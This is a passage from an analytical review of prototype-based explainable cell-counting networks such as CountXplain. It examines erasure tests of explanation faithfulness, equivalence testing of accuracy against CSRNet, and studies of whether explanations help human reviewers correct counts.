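Because the readout is an exact sum, the test can also measure how much each prototype contributes to the drop in the count. Suppose the count drops by 1.0, with 0.5 from cell prototype A, 0.1 from cell prototype B and 0.4 from background prototypes that now match better and subtract more. A user who looked only at the cell prototypes would miss 40% of the drop.

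Erasing one cell proves little, so a developer would erase a few hundred, one at a time, and report the average drop in the count and its spread. The developer could also erase the cells in a single image one after another until none are left. The count should fall in a straight line and end near zero. If it ends at six, the network is still counting six cells in an image that has none.

The edit itself can mislead, because a painted patch may have visible edges or an unnatural texture. Painting over an empty spot of the same size is a simple control, since the count shouldn't change. Pasting a cell into an empty area should raise the count by about 1, and erasing a speck of debris shouldn't change it. To check the effect of the surroundings, a developer can keep one cell and blur everything around it. For the synthetic VGG cells, the simulator could avoid edges altogether by redrawing the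 same scene without one of the bacteria.

Mohammed and colleagues report no test of this kind for CountXplain. They say there is no agreed way to evaluate explanations, and they rely on the survey of three experts and on comparisons of the prototypes with and without each training loss. The survey and comparisons show that the prototypes' pictures look like cells or background, but not that the cells in a new image cause the matches. The abstract of *Proto4DME* doesn't mention an erasure test either. The closest precedent is from Dobrescu and colleagues, who edited leaf photographs to check a post-hoc heatmap. Testing a trained cell counter in the same way would need no new labels, because the existing dots mark which cells to erase.

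## How strong is the evidence that accuracy is equal?

A counter with truthful explanations still has to count as well as the black box it replaces. For density map networks, the evidence that it can comes mostly from two pairs of averages reported by Mohammed and colleagues. Over five trials, CountXplain's MAE was 2.59 ± 0.23 cells on DCC and 3.42 ± 0.40 on IDCIA, compared with 2.61 ± 0.27 and 3.49 ± 0.68 for CSRNet. Networks that differ noticeably in accuracy could still produce averages this close, so it matters how large a difference these figures rule out.

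### Why a non-significant difference isn't enough

A significance test assumes that two networks are equally accurate and checks whether the data contradict that. If the data don't, the networks may be equally accurate, or the experiment may be too small and noisy to detect a difference.

Suppose CountXplain's true error on IDCIA were half a cell (about 14%) higher than CSRNet's. With five trials per network and the reported spread, a standard t-test would find a significant difference only about one time in four. With fewer trials, the test would miss the difference even more often.

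*MicroscopyMatching* makes this mistake when it claims that its counting and segmentation tool performs at a human level. Eight experts made 2,000 blind comparisons of the tool's output with human annotations and showed no significant preference (P = 0.44). The average rating and its uncertainty would have been better evidence. If ratings on the scale from −2 to +2 were independent and had a standard deviation of 1 point, 2,000 of them would estimate the average preference to within about 0.04 points, a margin small enough that most people would accept the result as a tie.

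### An equivalence test for CountXplain

Unlike an ordinary significance test, an equivalence test starts from the assumption that the networks' accuracy differs by an amount that matters. The researcher concludes that they are equivalent only if the data are strong enough evidence against that assumption. The researcher first chooses an equivalence margin, the largest difference in accuracy that would not matter in use, and then calculates a confidence interval for the true difference. The networks count as equivalent if the whole interval lies inside the margin. At the usual 5% error rate, this is a 90% interval, because the procedure combines two one-sided tests, one for each end of the margin. The researcher has to fix the margin before seeing the results, because it would otherwise be easy to choose one just wide enough to contain the interval.

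The published figures are enough for an approximate calculation. On DCC, the difference is 2.59 − 2.61 = −0.02 cells, and its standard error is

√(0.23²/5 + 0.27²/5) = 0.159.

A 95% interval extends 2.32 standard errors to each side, rather than the usual 1.96, because five trials give only a rough estimate of the spread. This gives −0.02 ± 0.37 cells, or −0.39 to +0.35, where positive numbers mean that CountXplain is less accurate.

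| | DCC | IDCIA |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CountXplain's MAE minus CSRNet's | −0.02 | −0.07 |
| Standard error | 0.159 | 0.353 |
| 95% interval | −0.39 to +0.35 | −0.92 to +0.78 |
| 90% interval | −0.32 to +0.28 | −0.75 to +0.61 |

The networks pass an equivalence test on both datasets with a margin of one cell, but only on DCC with a margin of half a cell. They fail on both with a margin of 10% of CSRNet's error, which is 0.26 cells on DCC and 0.35 on IDCIA. Mohammed and colleagues set no margin, and anyone who picks one now already knows which margins the networks would pass.

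The 5% error that the IDCIA biologists accept is a limit on the error in a single count, so it is not a suitable margin for judging two networks equivalent. On IDCIA, 5% of the average count is 7 cells. With that margin, a network with an MAE of 10 cells could pass as equivalent to CSRNet.

### Why the real uncertainty is larger

These intervals treat the five trials as independent experiments, but the trials reuse the same images. Mohammed and colleagues write that they trained the models in each trial on "a fixed random training split", which is ambiguous. If they drew a new split for each trial, any two IDCIA training sets of 100 images share at least 81. If they used one split throughout, the spread reflects only randomness in training, not how the result would change with other images.

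A common correction for repeated random splits adds the ratio of test to training images to the 1/5 in the variance. This makes the 95% interval about 2.2 times as wide on DCC (roughly ±0.8 cells) and 1.4 times as wide on IDCIA (roughly ±1.2 cells). The correction is meant for paired results, so these widths are only a guide.

The figures after ± are also ambiguous. The researchers call them standard deviations in the results table but say in the appendix that they report the mean and variance. If the figures are variances, the uncorrected 95% intervals become −0.75 to +0.71 on DCC and −1.16 to +1.02 on IDCIA.

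IDCIA has only 19 test images, so a single image can determine which network has the lower MAE. If the two networks' absolute errors on one image differ by 10 cells, that image shifts the difference in MAE by 0.53 cells, more than seven times the reported gap.

The intervals may be too wide in one respect. If both networks used the same splits, a hard test set would raise both errors, and this shared variation would cancel in an image-by-image comparison. That comparison needs the errors for individual images, which Mohammed and colleagues don't publish. If the gap between the two networks' errors had a standard deviation of 2 cells across images, narrowing the 90% interval to ±0.26 cells would take about (1.645 × 2 / 0.26)² = 160 test images, and DCC has 76.

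### How the researchers chose the settings

Mohammed and colleagues tried different settings, including the number of prototypes, and kept those with the lowest MAE for each dataset. They don't say which images they used to calculate these errors. Their training and test sets together contain every image in both datasets, so there was no separate third set. They may have held back some of the training images, since they mention validation performance and their published code keeps the training images in a folder called "trainval". If they used the test images instead, the reported errors are too low.

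Choosing the setting with the lowest measured error could easily matter more than the difference between the networks. Suppose five different numbers of prototypes all have the same true error on IDCIA. An average over five trials has a standard error of about 0.40/√5 = 0.18 cells, so the lowest of five such averages will typically be 1.16 × 0.18 = 0.21 cells below the true error, three times the reported gap of 0.07. CSRNet would benefit in the same way, because the researchers tuned it too, but CountXplain has more settings to tune, including the number of prototypes, the loss weights and the similarity threshold.

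CSRNet's MAE of 3.49 on IDCIA is also surprisingly low. In CellFMCount, Mohammed and colleagues trained it on about 1,100 DAPI images instead of 100, and its MAE was still 7.70 on test images with up to 250 cells. In the original IDCIA tests, its MAE was 18.64, possibly with other stains included. Differences in images and settings may explain the lower error, but it may also reflect an easy set of 19 test images or settings tuned on them.

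The tie also holds only for shrunken images. Resizing an 800 by 600 image to 256 by 256 leaves about 14% of its pixels.

CSRNet dates from 2018, but it is still a competitive baseline. It had the lowest MAE of the twelve established methods in CellFMCount. Only SAM-Counter, a new method built on SAM's encoder, did better, with an error 19% lower. SAM-Counter needed its whole encoder retrained on cells, and its error doubled to 44.24 when the encoder stayed frozen. It is unknown whether adding a prototype layer to the retrained encoder would preserve its accuracy. CellFMCount did not test CountXplain, although the same group had already published it.

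### Published errors on DCC, MBM and ADI

CountXplain matches the accuracy of its own backbone, but some other counters report much lower errors. *Interactive Dual Network With Adaptive Density Map for Automatic Cell Counting* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) reports a low error on MBM. It trains two networks together, one that counts cells and one that generates the target density maps, adapting the shape of each bump to the cells in the image. The table compares MAEs, measured in cells.

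| Method | Training images | DCC | MBM | ADI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CountXplain | 100 | 2.59 | – | – |
| CSRNet, tested with CountXplain | 100 | 2.61 | – | – |
| CSRNet, tested by Zheng and colleagues | About half of each dataset | 2.2 | 2.2 | 13.5 |
| Separate counter of Zheng and colleagues | About half of each dataset | 0.8 | 1.4 | 8.4 |
| Liu and colleagues | 15 (MBM), 50 (ADI) | – | 4.0 | 11.1 |
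| *MicroscopyMatching* | None from MBM or ADI | – | Below 10 | Below 10 |

The rows are hard to compare because the groups prepared the data differently. On ADI, Zheng and colleagues trained on about 100 images, twice as many as Liu and colleagues. Zheng's group also cut the MBM images into smaller patches, and they don't say whether they added up the patch counts for each image before calculating the error. If 1.4 is the error for a quarter of an image, the error for the whole image would be about 2.8 if the patch errors are independent, and up to 5.6 if they all have the same sign.

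There is some reason to suspect this. FCRN, an older density map network, had an error of 2.8 on MBM in Zheng and colleagues' tests, while Cohen and colleagues had measured 21.3 for a version of it with 15 training images. Zheng and colleagues cut up the DCC images too, but their error for CSRNet on DCC is close to the one in the CountXplain tests, which suggests that the DCC figures are for whole images.

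Each of Zheng and colleagues' results also comes from a single run, which a reviewer criticised. They replied that the variance was insignificant, for example 0.16 on ADI. If 0.16 is literally the variance, the standard deviation is 0.4 cells, as large as their lead over the best earlier method they tested on ADI. Liu and colleagues quote an error of 8.7 on ADI for a two-stage counter by Ciampi and colleagues, which is even closer to Zheng and colleagues' result.

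Liu and colleagues averaged five runs, but as with CountXplain, it is unclear whether the images they used to choose settings were separate from the test images. They chose settings on validation data, yet their training and test images add up to the whole of each dataset.

Their experiments also show how much accuracy depends on choices unrelated to explanation. With the same counting network, replacing fixed bumps in the target maps with adaptive ones cut the error on MBM from 14.3 to 4.0 cells. If a study gave only the self-explaining counter the better target maps, its prototypes could appear to have no effect on accuracy, or even to improve it, when they had actually reduced it.

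### What an average error hides

Two networks with the same MAE can make very different mistakes. In their CellFMCount results, Mohammed and colleagues group 275 test images by how crowded they are. The percentages are the shares of counts within 5% of the true number.

| Cells in image | Images | CSRNet MAE | CSRNet within 5% | SAM-Counter MAE | SAM-Counter within 5% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
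| Up to 250 | 198 | 7.70 | 38% | 9.17 | 47% |
| 251 to 500 | 34 | 25.54 | 53% | 21.41 | 59% |
| More than 500 | 43 | 119.99 | 28% | 82.33 | 47% |
| All | 275 | 27.46 | 39% | 22.12 | 49% |

The 43 most crowded images account for 68% of CSRNet's total error. SAM-Counter has the lower MAE overall because it does better on those images, but on sparse ones its MAE is higher than CSRNet's. A lab that grows sparse cultures could therefore choose the wrong network if it relied on overall MAE.

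MAE also doesn't show whether a network makes rare large errors. Two other networks in the benchmark, VGG-16 and C-FCRN+Aux, had nearly equal MAEs of 38.15 and 37.45. C-FCRN+Aux was within 5% of the true count more often, on 34% of the images compared with 25% for VGG-16. But its worst mistakes were bigger, so its root mean square error, which gives large mistakes more weight, was 123 compared with 84 for VGG-16.

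Because MAE ignores the sign of an error, it can't reveal a consistent undercount. In one very crowded example image, CSRNet's count was far too low. CountXplain could have more trouble with crowds than CSRNet because the density it predicts has a ceiling. With *e* at 0.0001, no similarity can exceed 9.2, so the density at a location can't exceed 9.2 times the sum of the positive weights. CSRNet's readout has no such limit. The ceiling may be too high to matter, but a test on 19 images could easily miss any undercount it causes.

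The direction of an error matters most near a decision threshold. Suppose two networks count mitoses with an MAE of 1, and a tumour needs 16 mitoses to get the highest score. One network always counts one too few, so it systematically understates how fast tumours are growing and scores every tumour with exactly 16 mitoses too low. The other is equally likely to count one too many or one too few, so it scores about half of those tumours too low and about half of the tumours with 15 mitoses too high.

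Errors can also be much larger on unfamiliar images. When Mohammed and colleagues tested SAM-Counter on stains it hadn't trained on, its MAE was 606 cells. The dataset's images with those stains contain 27 cells on average and at most 383, so the network must have counted hundreds of cells that weren't there. Always predicting zero would have given an MAE of about 27. The test images came from the same research group as the training images, and images from another laboratory could differ more because of its microscope and staining.

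*MicroscopyMatching* found the same weakness in two counters, a U-Net and DCL. Both were trained on DCC and the VGG cells and were clearly less accurate on MBM and ADI. DCL is probably Zheng and colleagues' separate counter, whose published code has that name.

The published results for CountXplain include none of these checks. Mohammed and colleagues report only its MAE, on images from the same collections as its training images. They don't give the share of counts within 5%, although several of them had proposed that measure for IDCIA. The abstract of *Proto4DME*, by Mohammed and Tavanapong, also mentions only MAE. At most, then, researchers have shown that these counters match black-box networks in average error on images similar to their training images.

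### How much people disagree

Disagreement between human counters is a natural starting point for setting an equivalence margin. If two experts typically differ by four cells on the same image, nobody could notice a 0.1-cell loss in accuracy in practice.

*MicroscopyMatching* compares its tool with five people who annotated the same images independently. The researchers treated one person's count as the truth, calculated another's MAE against it, and repeated this for every pair. They then scored the tool against each person in the same way, and its MAE fell within the range found between people. This comparison is more informative than their t-test, which again found no significant difference. But the annotators came from a digital health laboratory, and experienced cell biologists might disagree less, which would set a stricter standard.

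The datasets behind CountXplain don't include a measure of how much experts' counts differ. One biologist placed all the dots in DCC. For CellFMCount, a graduate student reviewed and corrected the undergraduates' dots, leaving one agreed count per image. Mohammed and colleagues cite an international study of how consistently laboratories score Ki-67, a marker of dividing cells, but only to show that accurate counts matter for evaluating treatment. They don't estimate disagreement on their own images.

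The equivalence margin should be only a fraction of the disagreement between human experts. If experts differed by four cells on DCC and a lab set the margin at four, a network with an MAE of 6 could count as equivalent to CSRNet.

Disagreement between annotators also makes it harder to tell networks apart, as label noise does with classifiers. Suppose two networks' errors have standard deviations of 2 and 3 cells around the true count, and the annotator's own errors have a standard deviation of 4. If the errors are independent, their variances add, so the measured errors have standard deviations of √(2² + 4²) ≈ 4.5 and √(3² + 4²) = 5.0. This shrinks the gap from 1 cell to about 0.5. Averaging four annotators' counts would halve the annotation error and widen the measured gap to about 0.8. A tie measured against one annotator's counts is therefore weaker evidence of equal accuracy than a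 tie measured against the average of several.

### Replication

CountXplain and Proto4DME share two authors, Mohammed and Tavanapong, who also helped create IDCIA and CellFMCount. Proto4DME is therefore not an independent check on CountXplain. The same researchers are likely to split data and tune baselines in similar ways, and a new design can appear to match a black box that was poorly tuned.

A model's accuracy relative to a black box can change when another group tests it. ExPeRT, for example, was slightly more accurate than its black box in the paper that introduced it, but less accurate than one when Bazargani and colleagues adapted it to spine images.

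No other group seems to have published a replication of CountXplain or Proto4DME. Replicating CountXplain would take fairly little work and computing, because its code and images are public and the layers it adds are small. CellFMCount would provide 275 DAPI test images instead of 19, and a published CSRNet result for comparison.

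## Do explanations help the people who check counts?

The errors reported for CountXplain and CSRNet were measured without a human reviewer. In a clinic, a person often reviews the network's count before anyone acts on it, so the final count is the one that needs to be accurate. Its accuracy depends on how many mistakes the network makes and how many of them the reviewer corrects. A slightly less accurate network could give better final counts if its explanations made its mistakes easier to see. The explanations could also make final counts worse, by leading reviewers to accept mistakes they would otherwise have corrected.

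In a hypothetical example, a black box misses 10 cells per image and a self-explaining network misses 12. Neither counts anything that isn't a cell.

| Network | Cells missed | Share the reviewer restores | Cells still missing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Black box | 10 | 20% | 8 |
| Self-explaining, mistakes easier to see | 12 | 50% | 6 |
| Self-explaining, reviewer too trusting | 12 | 10% | 10.8 |

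The self-explaining network gives the better final count if the reviewer restores more than a third of the cells it missed.

Corrections can also make a count worse. Suppose a network misses 10 cells and counts 10 specks of dust, so its total is right. A reviewer who removes eight specks but restores only two cells has corrected half of the mistakes, but the total is now six too low.

### Reviewing marked cells

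The best evidence on assisted counting comes from studies of mitosis counts. In *Computer-assisted mitotic count using a deep learning–based algorithm improves interobserver reproducibility*, Bertram, Aubreville and colleagues (2021) asked 23 pathologists to count mitoses in 50 skin tumours from dogs, three times each. The first time, they had no help. The second time, an algorithm chose the region with the most mitoses. The third time, it also marked likely mitoses and lookalikes in that region and displayed its confidence in each.

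The table shows how closely the pathologists agreed (1 is perfect agreement) and how often they placed a tumour on the correct side of five mitoses, a cutoff that helps predict how the disease will develop. A stain that highlights dividing cells helped establish the true counts, which were available for 40 of the tumours.

| Help | Agreement | Correct side of cutoff |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.70 | 75.8% |
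| Region chosen | 0.81 | 86.6% |
| Region chosen and cells marked | 0.92 | 91.7% |
| Algorithm alone | – | 95% |

About two thirds of the gain in accuracy came from choosing the region. The marks reduced the number of mitoses the pathologists missed by 38% but hardly changed the number of false positives. Everyone went through the three stages in the same order, so practice may account for some of the improvement.

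The algorithm alone was more accurate than the average pathologist using it. Its F1 score for individual mitoses was 0.83, compared with 0.79 for the assisted pathologists, and only two of the 23 beat the algorithm, both slightly. But the test favoured the algorithm, which had trained on slides from the same laboratory and scanner. Bertram and colleagues also excluded seven of 70 tumours because the algorithm had chosen a region outside the tumour. A pathologist would easily notice that mistake, so the study probably understates the value of human review.

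On the four tumours with fewer than five mitoses, the pathologists' accuracy fell from 75% to 50%, which was also the algorithm's accuracy. The drop occurred as soon as the algorithm chose the region, before any marks appeared. Four tumours are too few for a firm conclusion, but the average improvement may hide a loss on tumours like these.

A weaker algorithm can help too. In a 2025 clinical study, *Evaluating AI-Based Mitosis Detection for Breast Carcinoma in Digital Pathology*, the algorithm found only a moderate share of the mitoses and made many false detections. Two pathologists still assigned the correct mitotic score more often with its help, one improving from 62% to 76% and the other from 64% to 78%.

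Both studies tested visible detections, not prototypes. The marks show which cells the algorithm counted but not why, so the results are better evidence about the value of output that people can check object by object than about the value of explanations.

### How many mistakes reviewers catch

In *Are fast labeling methods reliable?*, Marzahl, Bertram and colleagues (2020) measured how often reviewers catch mistakes. They gave ten pathology experts images with mitoses already labelled, but had deleted 20% of the correct labels and added an equal number of fake ones. The experts knew that the labels were computer-generated but not that some were deliberately wrong. They had labelled the same images without help at least two weeks earlier.

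| Difficulty | Fakes marked without help | Fakes left in | Deleted mitoses marked without help | Deleted mitoses restored |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Easy | 14% | 71% | 66% | 41% |
| Medium | 17% | 77% | 43% | 26% |
| Hard | 26% | 84% | 26% | 18% |

The experts left in most of the fakes, although they had marked few of those objects when working alone. They also missed more of the deleted mitoses than they had alone. Averaged over the three difficulty levels, they removed about 23% of the fakes and restored about 28% of the deleted mitoses.

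Even so, their overall score for agreement with the true labels rose from 0.43 to 0.70, and the time per image fell from 338 to 111 seconds. Most of this improvement probably came from the labels they were given. If the score is the number of correct labels divided by the total of correct, missed and false ones, they would have scored 80 / (80 + 20 + 20) = 0.67 by accepting every label unchanged.

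Reviewers caught far more mistakes when the cells were easy to tell apart. In samples of fluid from horses' lungs, the same experts corrected 78% of the wrongly labelled cells and restored 78% of the deleted ones. An explanation that made a doubtful object easier to identify could therefore help reviewers catch many more mistakes.

How reviewers enter corrections may also matter. Marzahl and colleagues supplied finished labels, so a reviewer who did nothing accepted every mistake. In the study of dog tumours, the pathologists had to mark each mitosis they wanted to count, including those the algorithm had already found. This takes longer, but it makes them decide about every cell. No experiment here compares the two procedures on the same images.

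A number with no marks to check can also mislead experts. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and two weeks later with an algorithm's estimate. The estimates improved overall, but in about 7% of cases an expert abandoned a correct estimate because of wrong advice from the algorithm. Under time pressure, this didn't happen more often, but the resulting errors were larger. In their final answers, the experts gave the algorithm's estimate nearly as much weight as their own first estimate.

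### Prototypes beside a predicted number

The closest test of prototype explanations used fetal age, which ExPeRT also predicts. Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025), in *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, adapted ProtoPNet to estimate age in ranges of about two weeks. Nine sonographers and a junior obstetrician estimated age from 65 ultrasound images, first alone, then with the network's prediction, and finally with its prototypes and heatmaps as well.

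| Information | Clinicians' MAE (days) |
| --- | --- |
| Image only | 23.5 |
| Image and prediction | 15.7 |
| Image, prediction and explanation | 14.3 |
| Network alone | 9.4 |

The prediction clearly helped, but the further improvement with explanations was not statistically significant. Nicolson and colleagues compared the stages as if different people had taken part in each, but they also list each clinician's change in error, which allows a more precise comparison. On average, the error fell by 1.4 days with explanations, with a 95% interval from about a 4.5-day reduction to a 1.7-day increase. The results are therefore compatible with either a useful benefit or a small harm.

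Six clinicians became more accurate with explanations and four became less accurate. One of the four lost interest in the algorithm's predictions and stopped looking at them, and that clinician's error rose by 4.4 days. Another found the explanations unhelpful because evidence of the algorithm's accuracy would have been enough. None of the characteristics recorded beforehand, such as age or experience, predicted who would benefit.

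To measure how far the clinicians followed the network, the researchers used the weight of advice,

(final estimate − first estimate) / (network's estimate − first estimate).

If a clinician first estimates 150 days, the network predicts 190 and the final estimate is 176, the weight on the network's prediction is 26/40 = 0.65. The average weight was also 0.65 with predictions alone and 0.71 with explanations, not a significant difference. Confidence rose slightly with explanations, from 3.33 to 3.39 on a five-point scale, but reported trust did not.

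When clinicians saw explanations, they ignored network estimates that were better than their own more often than they followed ones that were worse. They would have been more accurate if they had copied the network. But clinicians normally determine fetal age by measuring structures such as the head, and none of these clinicians had been trained to judge it by eye. Biologists who count cells every day might be better at recognising when a network is wrong.

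ProtoPairNet's explanations might be easier to use because they require a simpler judgement. In an example from Gurung and colleagues, the network compares an image of a nine-year-old with two prototypes, labelled 9 and 80. The image exactly matches the first, so the network predicts 9. In other cases, the user only has to check whether the person looks older than one prototype and younger than the other. A biologist could similarly judge whether a culture looks more crowded than an image with 100 cells and less crowded than one with 200.

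According to the abstract of *ProtoPairNet*, user studies found the method more interpretable than existing ones, but the abstract doesn't describe the task or participants, name the comparison methods, or give any further results. Participants may have preferred the explanations, understood them better, or used them to catch more mistakes, and only catching more mistakes would directly improve a final count.

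*Adaptive example selection for prototype based explainable mitosis detection in digital pathology* (Banik, Kreutz-Delgado and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that explains a mitosis detector's confidence with real example images. For each candidate cell, the method retrieves a few examples that support calling it a mitosis and a few that count against it. Comparing them could help a pathologist decide about a doubtful cell. The detector's F1 score was 0.84 on a set of dog tumours. The abstract reports no test with pathologists, so its claim that the examples improve trust and practical adoption still needs evidence.

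### When people believe wrong answers

In *HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021), 950 people recruited online took part in 19 experiments on explanations for image classifiers, with 50 people in each. In one task, they saw a prediction with its explanation and judged whether the prediction was correct. The researchers hid the names of the classes so that people had to rely on the explanations. These are the results for bird photographs:

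| Explanation | Correct predictions believed | Wrong predictions believed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ProtoPNet | 73.2% | 53.6% |
| BagNet | 75.6% | 57.6% |
| GradCAM (post-hoc heatmap) | 72.4% | 67.2% |
| ProtoTree (decision tree of prototypes) | 66.0% | 62.8% |

People believed more than half of the wrong predictions with every type of explanation. ProtoPNet's explanations helped them most in telling right predictions from wrong ones. People believed its right predictions about 20 percentage points more often than its wrong ones, compared with 5 points for GradCAM. But when ProtoPNet's predictions were wrong, participants' judgements were not significantly different from guessing.

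Kim and colleagues attribute the results to confirmation bias, the tendency to accept evidence for what one already believes. But their experiment can't show that explanations increased belief in wrong predictions, because no group judged predictions without explanations. Nicolson and colleagues cite more direct evidence of harm, a study of antidepressant choices in which explanations of wrong predictions made clinicians' decisions worse.

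Participants in *HIVE* still valued the explanations. On average, they would have switched to a model without explanations only if it was 6.2 percentage points more accurate for low-risk uses and 10.9 points more accurate for high-risk ones. Both figures are larger than the accuracy that any of the six backbones lost when Chen and colleagues added ProtoPNet's prototype layer. People may therefore accept lower accuracy in return for explanations that barely help them spot mistakes.

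Showing more examples can make explanations more useful. *This Looks Like Those* (2023) introduced a network that illustrates each prototype with several image patches instead of one. In the paper's user study, people scored 62.1% with these explanations and 51.5% with ProtoPNet's, and only the 62.1% score was clearly better than guessing. CountXplain also shows several patches per prototype, so its explanations may be easier to use than the original ProtoPNet's.

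Later work has found both benefits and harms. A 2026 review, *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, found that 11 of 57 studies reported that clinicians' trust matched the system's competence. In one of these, explanations helped clinicians accept correct recommendations and reject wrong ones. Three of the 11 also reported problems such as over-reliance, particularly when explanations seemed highly reassuring or time was short.

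Measured over-reliance also depends on which answers the researchers treat as correct. In *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation* (2026), 51 people appeared to follow wrong advice in 15.6% of their decisions on 50 medical images. The rate fell to 7.8% when the researchers used new labels from independent radiologists and kept only the 27 unambiguous images. The reported changes imply a rate of about 11.4% on those 27 images under the old labels, so dropping the ambiguous images accounts for slightly more than half of the fall. A study of cell counting would face the same problem, because a reviewer who rejects a detection that matches the labels may disagree with the person who placed the dots.

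### The comparison that is missing

No published study seems to have tested whether prototype explanations help people correct more counting errors than a plain density map does. In CountXplain's survey, experts judged whether boxes marked cells or artefacts, but they didn't correct any counts.

A direct test could use one trained CountXplain network with three displays: the total alone, the total with the density map, and the total with the density map and the prototypes. The network's counts would be identical in all three, so any difference in the readers' final counts would come from the display. Each reader would see each image only once, and different readers would see it in different displays, so that practice and memory couldn't give the prototypes an advantage.

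If reviewers catch 30% of errors with the density map and 40% with prototypes, the test would need about 350 errors per display for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. This assumes independent judgements. If several reviewers check the same images, their judgements would not be fully independent, so the test would need more errors.

The test should also measure how often reviewers make a correct count wrong. For example, if CountXplain's cell heatmap highlights debris that the network didn't count, a reviewer might subtract a cell for it. That mistake is less likely with the plain density map, where the debris hardly shows.
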